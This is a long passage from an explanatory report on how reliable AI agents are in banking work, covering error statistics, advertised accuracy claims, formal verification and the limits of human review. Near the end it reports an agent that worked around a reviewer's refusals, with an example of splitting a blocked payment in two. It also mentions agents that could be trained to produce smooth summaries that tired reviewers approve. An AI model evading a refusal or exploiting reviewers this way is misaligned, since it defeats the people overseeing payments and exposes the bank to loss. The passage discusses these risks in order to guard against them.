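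This removes mistakes in the calculation but not in its inputs. If the agent passes on last year's £240,000, the calculator will divide it by £160,000 and return exactly 1.5. Database queries have the same weakness. A query can run without errors but answer the wrong question, for example by averaging the furniture maker's balance over 24 months when the policy asks for 12. Tiwari's prototype produced the right query and result in all six test cases, but six cases are too few to establish a low error rate.

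### Citations and records

A bank can require the agent to support each claim with a page number and the exact words or figures on that page. Ordinary software can then check that the page contains them. The agent would have no page to cite for the customer's renewed contract, so the software would reject the claim. If the agent invented a quotation, the software would find no match.

The misread cash flow would pass, because £240,000 does appear in the accounts, one column to the right. A person, such as the loan officer, or a second model has to read the passage to see whether it supports the claim. Some tests now require this check. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test by the company Harvey, three judges check each piece of work against its source documents, and work with a serious hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

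Citations are even less useful for catching omissions. Every claim in the memo could be cited correctly while the memo leaves out the leases on page 31. A fixed list of required entries helps, because the agent then has to write either "lease payments: £40,000, page 31" or "lease payments: none found". The second entry would be false, but the officer could see and check it. This works only for items that someone thought to put on the list.

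The bank can also compare the agent's entries with records that the agent did not produce. If the company number in the search for court judgments does not match the one on the loan application, the agent has searched for the wrong company. To establish that both directors passed the sanctions check, the bank should take the result straight from the screening system and ignore the agent's account. The memo would then not go ahead, because the second result is missing. Comparing records in this way is probably the most reliable remedy for wrong tool use and false reports, since it does not require the agent to notice or report a mistake.

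Comparison could also catch the misread cash flow if the company files its accounts in a form that labels each figure with its year. If the bank has only a scanned copy, it may have nothing to compare the figure with. The record used for comparison must also be independent and correct. Forged accounts will be consistent from page to page, just as the forged invoice matched the supplier's file because the software had copied the invoice into it.

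### Permission to decline

If the form doesn't allow blanks, the agent has to enter something even when it can't find the fact. The bank can let the agent write "not found" and pass the question to the loan officer. For the customer's contract, the officer would call the company to ask.

Instructing a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can also make it decline questions it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test of three older OpenAI models. With that instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped hallucinating, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave some false answers and had particular trouble when pieces of evidence conflicted. Newer models may do better. At the 10% rate, if a bank handled 50 loan files a day with 40 answerable entries in each, its staff would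 have to look up 200 facts a day that the agent could have supplied. At three minutes each, that would take ten hours.

The bank can choose how cautious the agent should be by comparing costs. Suppose having an employee look up an entry costs £5 and correcting a wrong one costs £50 on average. If the agent is 80% sure, answering costs an average of 20% × £50, or £10, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, answering costs £2.50 on average, so it should answer. The two options cost the same at 90%, which is also the threshold for a penalty of 9 in the scoring by Kalai and colleagues. An entry that could decide the whole loan, such as the cash flow, would need a higher threshold than the company's postcode.

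Such a threshold catches an error only when the agent gives the entry a low confidence rating. An agent that has read the wrong column may still give the £240,000 a high rating and enter it. The models that scored below zero when they were told the penalties were also generally overconfident. Before relying on a 90% threshold, the bank should check on a sample of its own loan files whether entries that the agent rates as 90% certain are right nine times out of ten.

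## What a claimed error rate can prove

A bank choosing an agent usually sees the supplier's accuracy figure before testing the agent on its own files. Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent advertises 99.9% accuracy. This is a reliability claim, a statement that a system makes errors no more often than a given rate under given conditions. The advertisement gives the rate, one error in 1,000, but not the conditions.

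The supplier may have tested the agent on 1,000 invoices by having it copy 20 fields from each, such as the payee, the amount and the due date. If the agent got 20 of the 20,000 fields wrong, it copied 99.9% of fields correctly. But if each error was in a different invoice, 2% of the invoices contained an error, and a bank that handles 300 payments a day would get about six faulty payment orders a day.

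The supplier could also reach 99.9% by leaving out the invoices that the agent declined to process, or by testing only clean digital files when half of the bank's invoices are scans. In fraud detection, accuracy can be almost meaningless. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that passes every payment is right 99.9% of the time and never catches a fraud.

The bank also needs to know who decided which outputs were wrong. If 1% of the entries in the answer key are wrong, an agent that makes no mistakes will score 99%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty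 and the judge. The claimed error rate also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, which the supplier may since have replaced.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the bank settles all of this with its own test. It picks 1,000 invoices at random from its files, has two employees agree on the right answers, and counts an invoice as wrong if any field is wrong. The agent gets all 1,000 invoices right.

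If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets all n independent invoices right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 correct invoices is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate makes that chance smaller. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper limit. The bank can rule out any higher rate if it accepts a 5% risk of being misled by a lucky result.

The limit for n clean trials is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. To show that an agent makes fewer than one error in a million, the bank would need about three million clean trials. At 6,300 payments a month, that would take almost 40 years.

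Even a perfect score on 1,000 invoices thus falls short of proving 99.9% accuracy, which takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000, the observed rate matches the advertisement, but the upper limit rises. The bank now has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.47%. At that rate, a card issuer that makes ten million decisions a day would make about 47,000 errors a day instead of the advertised 10,000.

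| Test result | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit | Errors in 10 million decisions at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 wrong in 1,000 | 0% | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 wrong in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 10 wrong in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 17,000 |
| 100 wrong in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 12,000 |
| 0 wrong in 3 million | 0% | 0.0001% | 10 |

None of this shows that the supplier exaggerated, since one mistake in 1,000 is also compatible with a true rate of about 0.005%, or 500 errors in ten million decisions. But a bank that has to set aside money for losses should plan for the upper limit until it has a larger sample.

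The calculation also assumes that the supplier reports every test. If the supplier tries 20 versions of the agent on 1,000 invoices each, and each version has a true error rate of 0.3%, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will get all 1,000 right. The supplier can then advertise that version's perfect score.

### Errors over twenty steps

An agent takes many steps to process an invoice, and a mistake at any of them can make the payment wrong. If it takes 20 independent steps and succeeds at each 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one invoice in five would go wrong. To get 99% of invoices right, the agent would have to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

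Real agents may do better than this. An agent can correct some mistakes later, for example by checking whether the lines of an invoice add up to the total. Failures also tend to cluster, because a bad scan causes errors at several steps, and ten errors in one invoice spoil only one payment. If all the failures fell on the same invoices, 99% of invoices would still come out right. The bank therefore cannot work out the error rate for finished payments from the success rate of each step, and has to measure it on the payments themselves.

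### Where the calculation breaks down

A test is a good guide to future payments only if they resemble the test cases. The manufacturer might start buying from an American supplier, whose invoices give the due date of 4 March as 3/4. An agent that has seen only British invoices could schedule the payment for 3 April, and it would repeat the mistake on every such invoice, however well it did in the test.

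The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 1,000 test invoices came from 20 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent reads each layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The bank has then effectively run only 20 trials. After a perfect score, the upper limit on the share of layouts that the agent misreads is about 14%.

Correlated failures also change when losses occur. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 300 payments a day, the agent might misdirect one payment every three or four days, which the bank could handle as routine. The average would be the same if the agent made no mistakes for 999 days and then misdirected all 300 payments on the next, but the bank might not survive that day's losses.

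Fraudsters choose which invoices to send. If one forged design in 1,000 gets past the agent, a fraudster can keep varying his designs until he finds it, then send it to every customer of the bank. The agent's error rate on those later invoices would be close to 100%.

Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero when the supplier updates the model. If a new version arrives every month, the bank can observe at most 6,300 payments per version. Even if all of them are correct, the bank can show only that the error rate is below about one in 2,100. Results for the old version are still useful evidence if the change was small, but the bank may have to rely on the supplier's claim that it was. This is why the Agent Reliability Profile lapses after a material change.

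An error rate also counts a misspelled street name the same as a £20 million payment to a forger. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If one agent makes ten £50 mistakes in 10,000 invoices and another makes a single £20 million mistake in the same number, the second has a tenth of the error rate but 40,000 times the loss. A sample is also unlikely to include the expensive mistakes. If one invoice in 100,000 leads to such a loss, a test of 1,000 invoices has a 99% chance of containing none.

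### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could then demonstrate extremely high reliability for complex software, even if the software had it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that their work was prompted by a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability of less than 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 340 years.

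Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of running for another t hours without failing at roughly t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

Engineers usually start with some opinion of the software's reliability. They may know that an experienced team wrote it, or that a similar product has worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence helps too little, because a good development process doesn't imply a particular failure rate and the earlier product differs from the new one. Fixing bugs found in testing brings diminishing returns, because the remaining bugs seldom show up.

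If two separately written programs each failed once in 1,000 cases, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same case only once in a million. In practice, programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A bank that uses a second language model to check the first has the same problem. If both models misread the same smudged scans, their joint error rate may be much closer to one in 1,000 than to one in a million.

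According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

A bank could use software to generate three million test invoices cheaply, and the right answer for each would be known in advance, so the number of trials need not be an obstacle. But the result would apply only to the kinds of invoice that the generator produces, which would not include forgeries that its designers never thought of.

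For most payments, the bank can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion. If it can accept one wrong payment in 10,000, about 30,000 trials without an error would be enough, which is a lot of work but feasible. Littlewood and Strigini's argument matters more for failures that the bank could not tolerate even once, such as an agent emptying the bank's account at the central bank. Since no feasible test can rule this out, the bank should not give the agent enough access to do it.

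### How consistently agents work

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, looked for what an average success rate leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed details such as date formats, and made some of the tools fail.

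One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts overall. One always fails at the same fifth of the tasks, so its consistency is 1, and the bank can learn to give those tasks to an employee. The other succeeds 80% of the time at every task, so its consistency is 0.36, and it has only a 33% chance of getting a given task right five times in a row.

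Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low, and that agents often failed when they repeated a task they were able to do. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Their combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability showed only small improvements over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and very slight gains on GAIA.

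Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but that does not necessarily help a bank decide which cases to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every invoice and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings do not show which invoices it got wrong. Models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse.

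The researchers kept safety out of the combined score so that good averages could not hide rare disasters. Recent models broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, a kind of error that would concern a bank.

This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but weaker evidence about any particular bank's agent. With only 26 tasks, an agent that got them all right could still have an error rate of 11%, by the same calculation as before. A language model judged the safety violations, and each test used only one set of software around the models. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The study also excluded deliberate attacks, so the results for reworded requests do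 not show how an agent would handle a forger.

### Advertised accuracy

Regulators have seldom examined an advertised error rate closely. One exception is in health care, where Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000, which is the same rate, for "severe" ones. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

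The company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty to test. But if the rate refers to whole summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to support the claim. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person.

The case ended in September 2024 without a ruling on whether the figures were right. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The settlement involved no payment, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, but it requires Pieces to define any such figure it advertises and disclose the calculation method. A bank could put the same requirement in its contract with a supplier.

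Legal research offers a better test, because outsiders measured the products. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to leading research tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

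LexisNexis could reply that it had promised real citations, not correct answers. That may be a fair reading of the advertisement, but a lawyer who saw "hallucination-free" would probably expect more than that. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products. The study does show that refuting a reliability claim can take much less evidence than proving one. A single invented case is enough to refute a claim of zero hallucinations, while two hundred questions are far too few to establish an accuracy of 99.9%.

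American securities cases have mostly dealt with whether the AI did the work at all, a cruder question than its error rate. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering product removed the need for human order-taking, when people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 the authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases automatically. They alleged that contractors did the work and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

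The Presto and Nate cases suggest that a bank should ask any supplier whether people corrected the outputs before anyone counted the errors. An agent might get 97% of invoices right, and the supplier's staff might fix most of the rest. The advertised 99.9% would then be the accuracy of the agent and the staff together. If the bank ran the agent without them, it would get 30 errors in 1,000 invoices instead of one.

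In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The scrutiny may deter some false claims, but securities law protects investors, so a bank that buys an inaccurate agent will mainly have to rely on its own tests and its contract.

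### Proof as an alternative to testing

For some faults, a bank can do better than testing by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input it could receive. A ten-byte file can have more than 10²⁴ different contents, which is too many to test individually, but a proof covers them all. The rule of three does not apply because a proof does not rely on a sample.

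Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had the model Claude write these proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expected result of these tests into proofs, and a small trusted program checked each one.

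EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 points where test data enter the libraries. They show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor and operating system. The libraries may still have other bugs.

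Proof is an exception to the pessimism about testing, and banks could use it where they most need certainty. A bank that has only tested the hard limit in its payment gateway might prove that the gateway never releases more than £1 million a day on the agent's behalf, whatever the agent requests. The proof would not depend on how the agent works, so it would still hold after every update to the agent's model, as long as the gateway stayed the same.

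But a proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the formal requirement is only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns zero passes. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0 instead of 7, yet the proof that it meets the requirement is valid.

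They also measured how often AI-written programs come with proofs of this kind. When they reproduced another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7, the checking software accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of coding problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement for their result, and only 1.9% had one tied to a separate specification. The 1.9% is a strict measure, because a good requirement can also appear inside the program itself. In the researchers' own system, every accepted program was tied to a specification, but between 11% and 15% failed hidden tests. A claim that 99.1% of programs are verified can therefore mislead a buyer as easily as a claim of 99.9% accuracy.

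*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how an AI can make a false statement provable. A system that translates mathematics into formal language received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system translated the claim with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress the need for experts, but anyone can check the example.

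A proof about one part of a system does not establish that the rest is correct. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Engineers had formally verified strong security properties for certain parts of that system, but not for the whole.

The larger difficulty for banks is that many of the agent's decisions have no formal definition of a right answer. A bank can prove that every payment goes to an account number in the supplier's file, but not that the number belongs to the supplier, because that depends on facts outside the computer. If a fraudster's number has got into the file, paying the fraudster still satisfies the proved rule. The agent can only judge from evidence whether an invoice is genuine or a borrower will repay, so the bank has to estimate the error rate for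 those decisions from cases.

### Comparison with human error

It would be unreasonable to reject an agent for making one error in 1,000 cases if the clerks it replaces make ten in 1,000. A bank that demands proof of perfection from software but no proof from its staff may end up with more errors. But the claim that people make more errors also needs evidence, and the fair way to test it is to measure both error rates on the same cases.

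Comparing the agent's everyday results with the clerks' can mislead in either direction. If the agent handles the clean digital invoices and passes the damaged scans to clerks, the clerks can have a higher error rate even if they read every kind of invoice better. The agent may look worse if the bank checks its work closely but learns of clerks' mistakes only when a supplier complains.

Instead, the bank could give the same 5,000 past invoices to the agent and to experienced clerks. The clerks would have their usual workload and could telephone suppliers if their job normally allows it, with someone playing the supplier. Graders would then mark the results without knowing whose they were. Suppose they found this:

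| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 4,935 | 40 |
| Agent wrong | 15 | 10 |

The clerks made 50 errors (1%) and the agent made 25 (0.5%). To test whether the difference could be luck, the bank can look at the invoices that only one of them got wrong. The clerks got 40 of these wrong and the agent got 15 wrong. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about one time in a thousand, so the bank could reasonably conclude that the agent was more accurate on invoices like these.

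The bank should still look at the errors themselves. A random sample of 5,000 invoices may contain hardly any forgeries, so the bank should add a set of known forgeries and report those results separately. The agent could make fewer errors than the clerks on ordinary invoices but many more on forged ones. Its mistakes may also spread further. A clerk who misunderstands American dates gets them wrong only on the invoices she handles, whereas an agent with the same misunderstanding gets them wrong on every invoice, perhaps at several banks.

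The table also shows that a clerk working independently found the right answer on 15 of the 25 invoices that the agent got wrong. This gives a first idea of how much a clerk could add to the agent's work, but a reviewer who sees the agent's answer before forming her own might not do as well.

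## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer removes some of the agent's errors and adds a few of her own. She may overlook a wrong account number, or she may reject a genuine payment because the amount looks odd. Her catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that she detects and corrects. Her false-override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that she changes or rejects. If the agent's error rate is e, the error rate after review is:

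e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors she misses and the second covers those she creates. Suppose she catches 60% of wrong payments and wrongly rejects 0.5% of right ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the result depends on the agent:

| Agent's error rate | Wrong before review, per 10,000 payments | Missed by the reviewer | Right payments she rejects | Wrong after review |
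|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 48 | 248 (2.5%) |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 90 (0.9%) |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 50 | 54 (0.54%) |

If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, review lowers the error rate only to about 0.9%. If the agent gets 0.1% wrong, the same reviewer raises the rate to about 0.54%, more than five times what it was. Review reduces errors only when the agent's own error rate is above about 0.83%.

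Like any plain error rate, the formula weights all errors equally. A wrongly rejected payment usually leads only to a phone call and some delay, so a bank might sensibly accept 50 of those to stop six wrong payments. The formula also treats c and f as fixed, although both depend on how often errors turn up and how the bank organizes the work.

### Rare errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise machines. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose the skill to take over because they get no practice. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than its staff,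 the staff can hardly check each decision as it happens. She based these arguments on earlier studies and did not run an experiment herself.

Later experiments measured how often people miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

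Follow-up work found that most of this comes from people answering "no" more readily, not from a loss of eyesight or skill. People who answer "no" more readily also raise fewer false alarms, which affects the formula. As the agent improves, the reviewer's catch rate and false-override rate should both fall until she is approving nearly everything. The percentages from luggage pictures won't carry over to invoices, but there is no obvious reason for the tendency to disappear.

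Crosman (2026) reported in June, in *Another potential AI problem*, that bank leaders were starting to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested how well people use a model's advice on loans. They recruited 732 people online and showed each one 40 past loans from an American lender. For each loan, participants saw the seven facts the model used, including the borrower's income and the interest rate, and estimated the chance of default. They scored each estimate as one minus the square of its difference from the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. An estimate of 30% scored 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if the borrower defaulted.

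| Who made the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's estimate, then learned each outcome | 0.779 |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| People who made their own estimate first, then saw the model's and could revise | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

The model helped people, but every group did worse than the model alone. Participants could not tell how accurate the model was, or how accurate they were. In two of the groups, the more confident participants did slightly worse. People generally did not rely more on the model when its estimates were better, although those who saw an explanation of each loan estimate did so to some extent. A parallel experiment with 1,156 people, who judged whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, gave similar results. In that experiment,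 the model's advice also pushed people more strongly towards higher risk estimates for black defendants than for white ones.

These participants were not loan officers, and they had no information about the borrower beyond what the model was given. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people second-guess a model using the same data, but weak evidence about reviewers who can find out more, for example by telephoning the supplier.

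*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but to outperform both when the people were better.

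Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. When identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, a bank should worry most about human review of tasks where its AI agent is more accurate than its clerks.

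Those experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI in October, with AI agents doing the searching, reading and calculation. From 420 papers, they again found that AI improved people's performance, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The agents may have misread some papers, since human audits covered only 30 at each stage, but the agreement with the earlier work is reassuring.

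"The better of the two" is a high standard, because a bank has to choose between the agent and the clerk before it knows which will do better. Picking the winner afterwards also slightly overstates its performance when both scores are noisy. The results vary widely. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That supports having the reviewer check something the agent did not, although the comparison cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

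Reviewers do not always defer to the AI, either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The professionals knew which kind they had, and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

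The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Yet the discriminatory advice had an effect. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. A small push in the same direction on every decision can change the overall result even if reviewers ignore most of the advice.

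The best evidence for human reviewers comes from real-world lending. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes an experiment in which loan evaluators and an algorithm together outperformed either alone. The evaluators added value when they overrode the algorithm mainly where they noticed it contradicting itself, but decisions got worse when they disagreed with it too often. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small business lending, finds that loan officers contribute "soft" information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is not in the data. Distrust of the algorithm and mental fatigue reduce that contribution. Judging officers by both the number and the quality of their loans increased the value of soft information but made distrust and fatigue more harmful.

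### Approving an agent's work

An agent produces work that may look complete, unlike a loan score, which is a single number. The closest experiments come from programming, where it is easy to check whether the work is right.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent fault, which broke a written requirement but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

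The programmers fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. The success rate rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. For a bank, this suggests choosing reviewers who know payments well over those who know the agent well.

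The catch rate might be lower in real work. Two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a fault of some kind, which should have kept people suspicious. Even so, their alertness seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

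*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how reviewers' behavior changes over months, which experiments lasting an hour or two cannot show. It used public records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Over the same seven months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

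This looks like habituation, but Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. The agents probably improved in 2025, and if they did, reviewers were partly right to approve more and comment less. The records show that scrutiny declined, but not that more errors got through.

Agents also ask permission while they work, and people often stop reading the requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. A bank whose staff approve 500 requests in a row should therefore be slow to treat that record as a reason to give the agent more freedom.

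An agent may work around a reviewer's refusal. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent found another way to continue. If a reviewer at a bank rejected a £60,000 payment, an agent might prepare two payments of £30,000 instead. The payment software should therefore apply the refusal to the supplier and the invoice, so that it blocks the smaller payments too.

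### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further than the experiments, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill at the underlying task. People acquire all three by doing the work, so the more work the agent does, the less able they become to judge it. This leaves them least prepared for rare and unfamiliar cases, where oversight matters most.

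They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make users even less attentive.

The paper reviews existing evidence and contains no new experiment. It cites older research on automation, studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and programmers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. This evidence makes the decline in skill plausible, but none of it comes from following payment reviewers for a year and measuring how many errors they catch at the beginning and the end, which is what a bank would need to know. The feedback loop has less support,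 and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential.

People may adapt to agents, as they learned not to believe everything a search engine returned. Against this, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people using a search engine have a document to evaluate, while people using an agent must authorize actions in a long plan that is already under way. That difference makes adapting harder, but not necessarily impossible. In the programming experiment, the catch rate for silent faults rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions turned out. This is some evidence that people can learn to review agents if they find out what they missed, though in ordinary work they often don't.

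Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design for the reviewer's attention as carefully as they design the agent. They do not conclude that banks or anyone else should abandon human oversight.

### Two Citigroup payments

A bank that doubts one reviewer may add a second and a third. If each independently missed 40% of wrong payments, only 6.4% would get past all three. Two cases at Citigroup, neither involving AI, show why the real figure can be much higher.

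In August 2020 Citibank was handling the payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and meant to send the lenders about $8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal "wash" account, so that the principal stayed in the bank. But Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that the software sent every payment out of the bank unless someone overrode that default. Citibank required three people to approve the transaction, which it called "six-eye" approval. INSOL Europe attributes the mistaken payment to human error in ticking and unticking boxes.

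According to the trial court's opinion, keeping the principal inside Citibank required changing three settings, but the staff had changed only one. All three people involved in the payment believed that changing one setting was enough. The third approved the payment with a note that the principal was going to the internal wash account. Citibank then sent the lenders nearly $1 billion of its own money.

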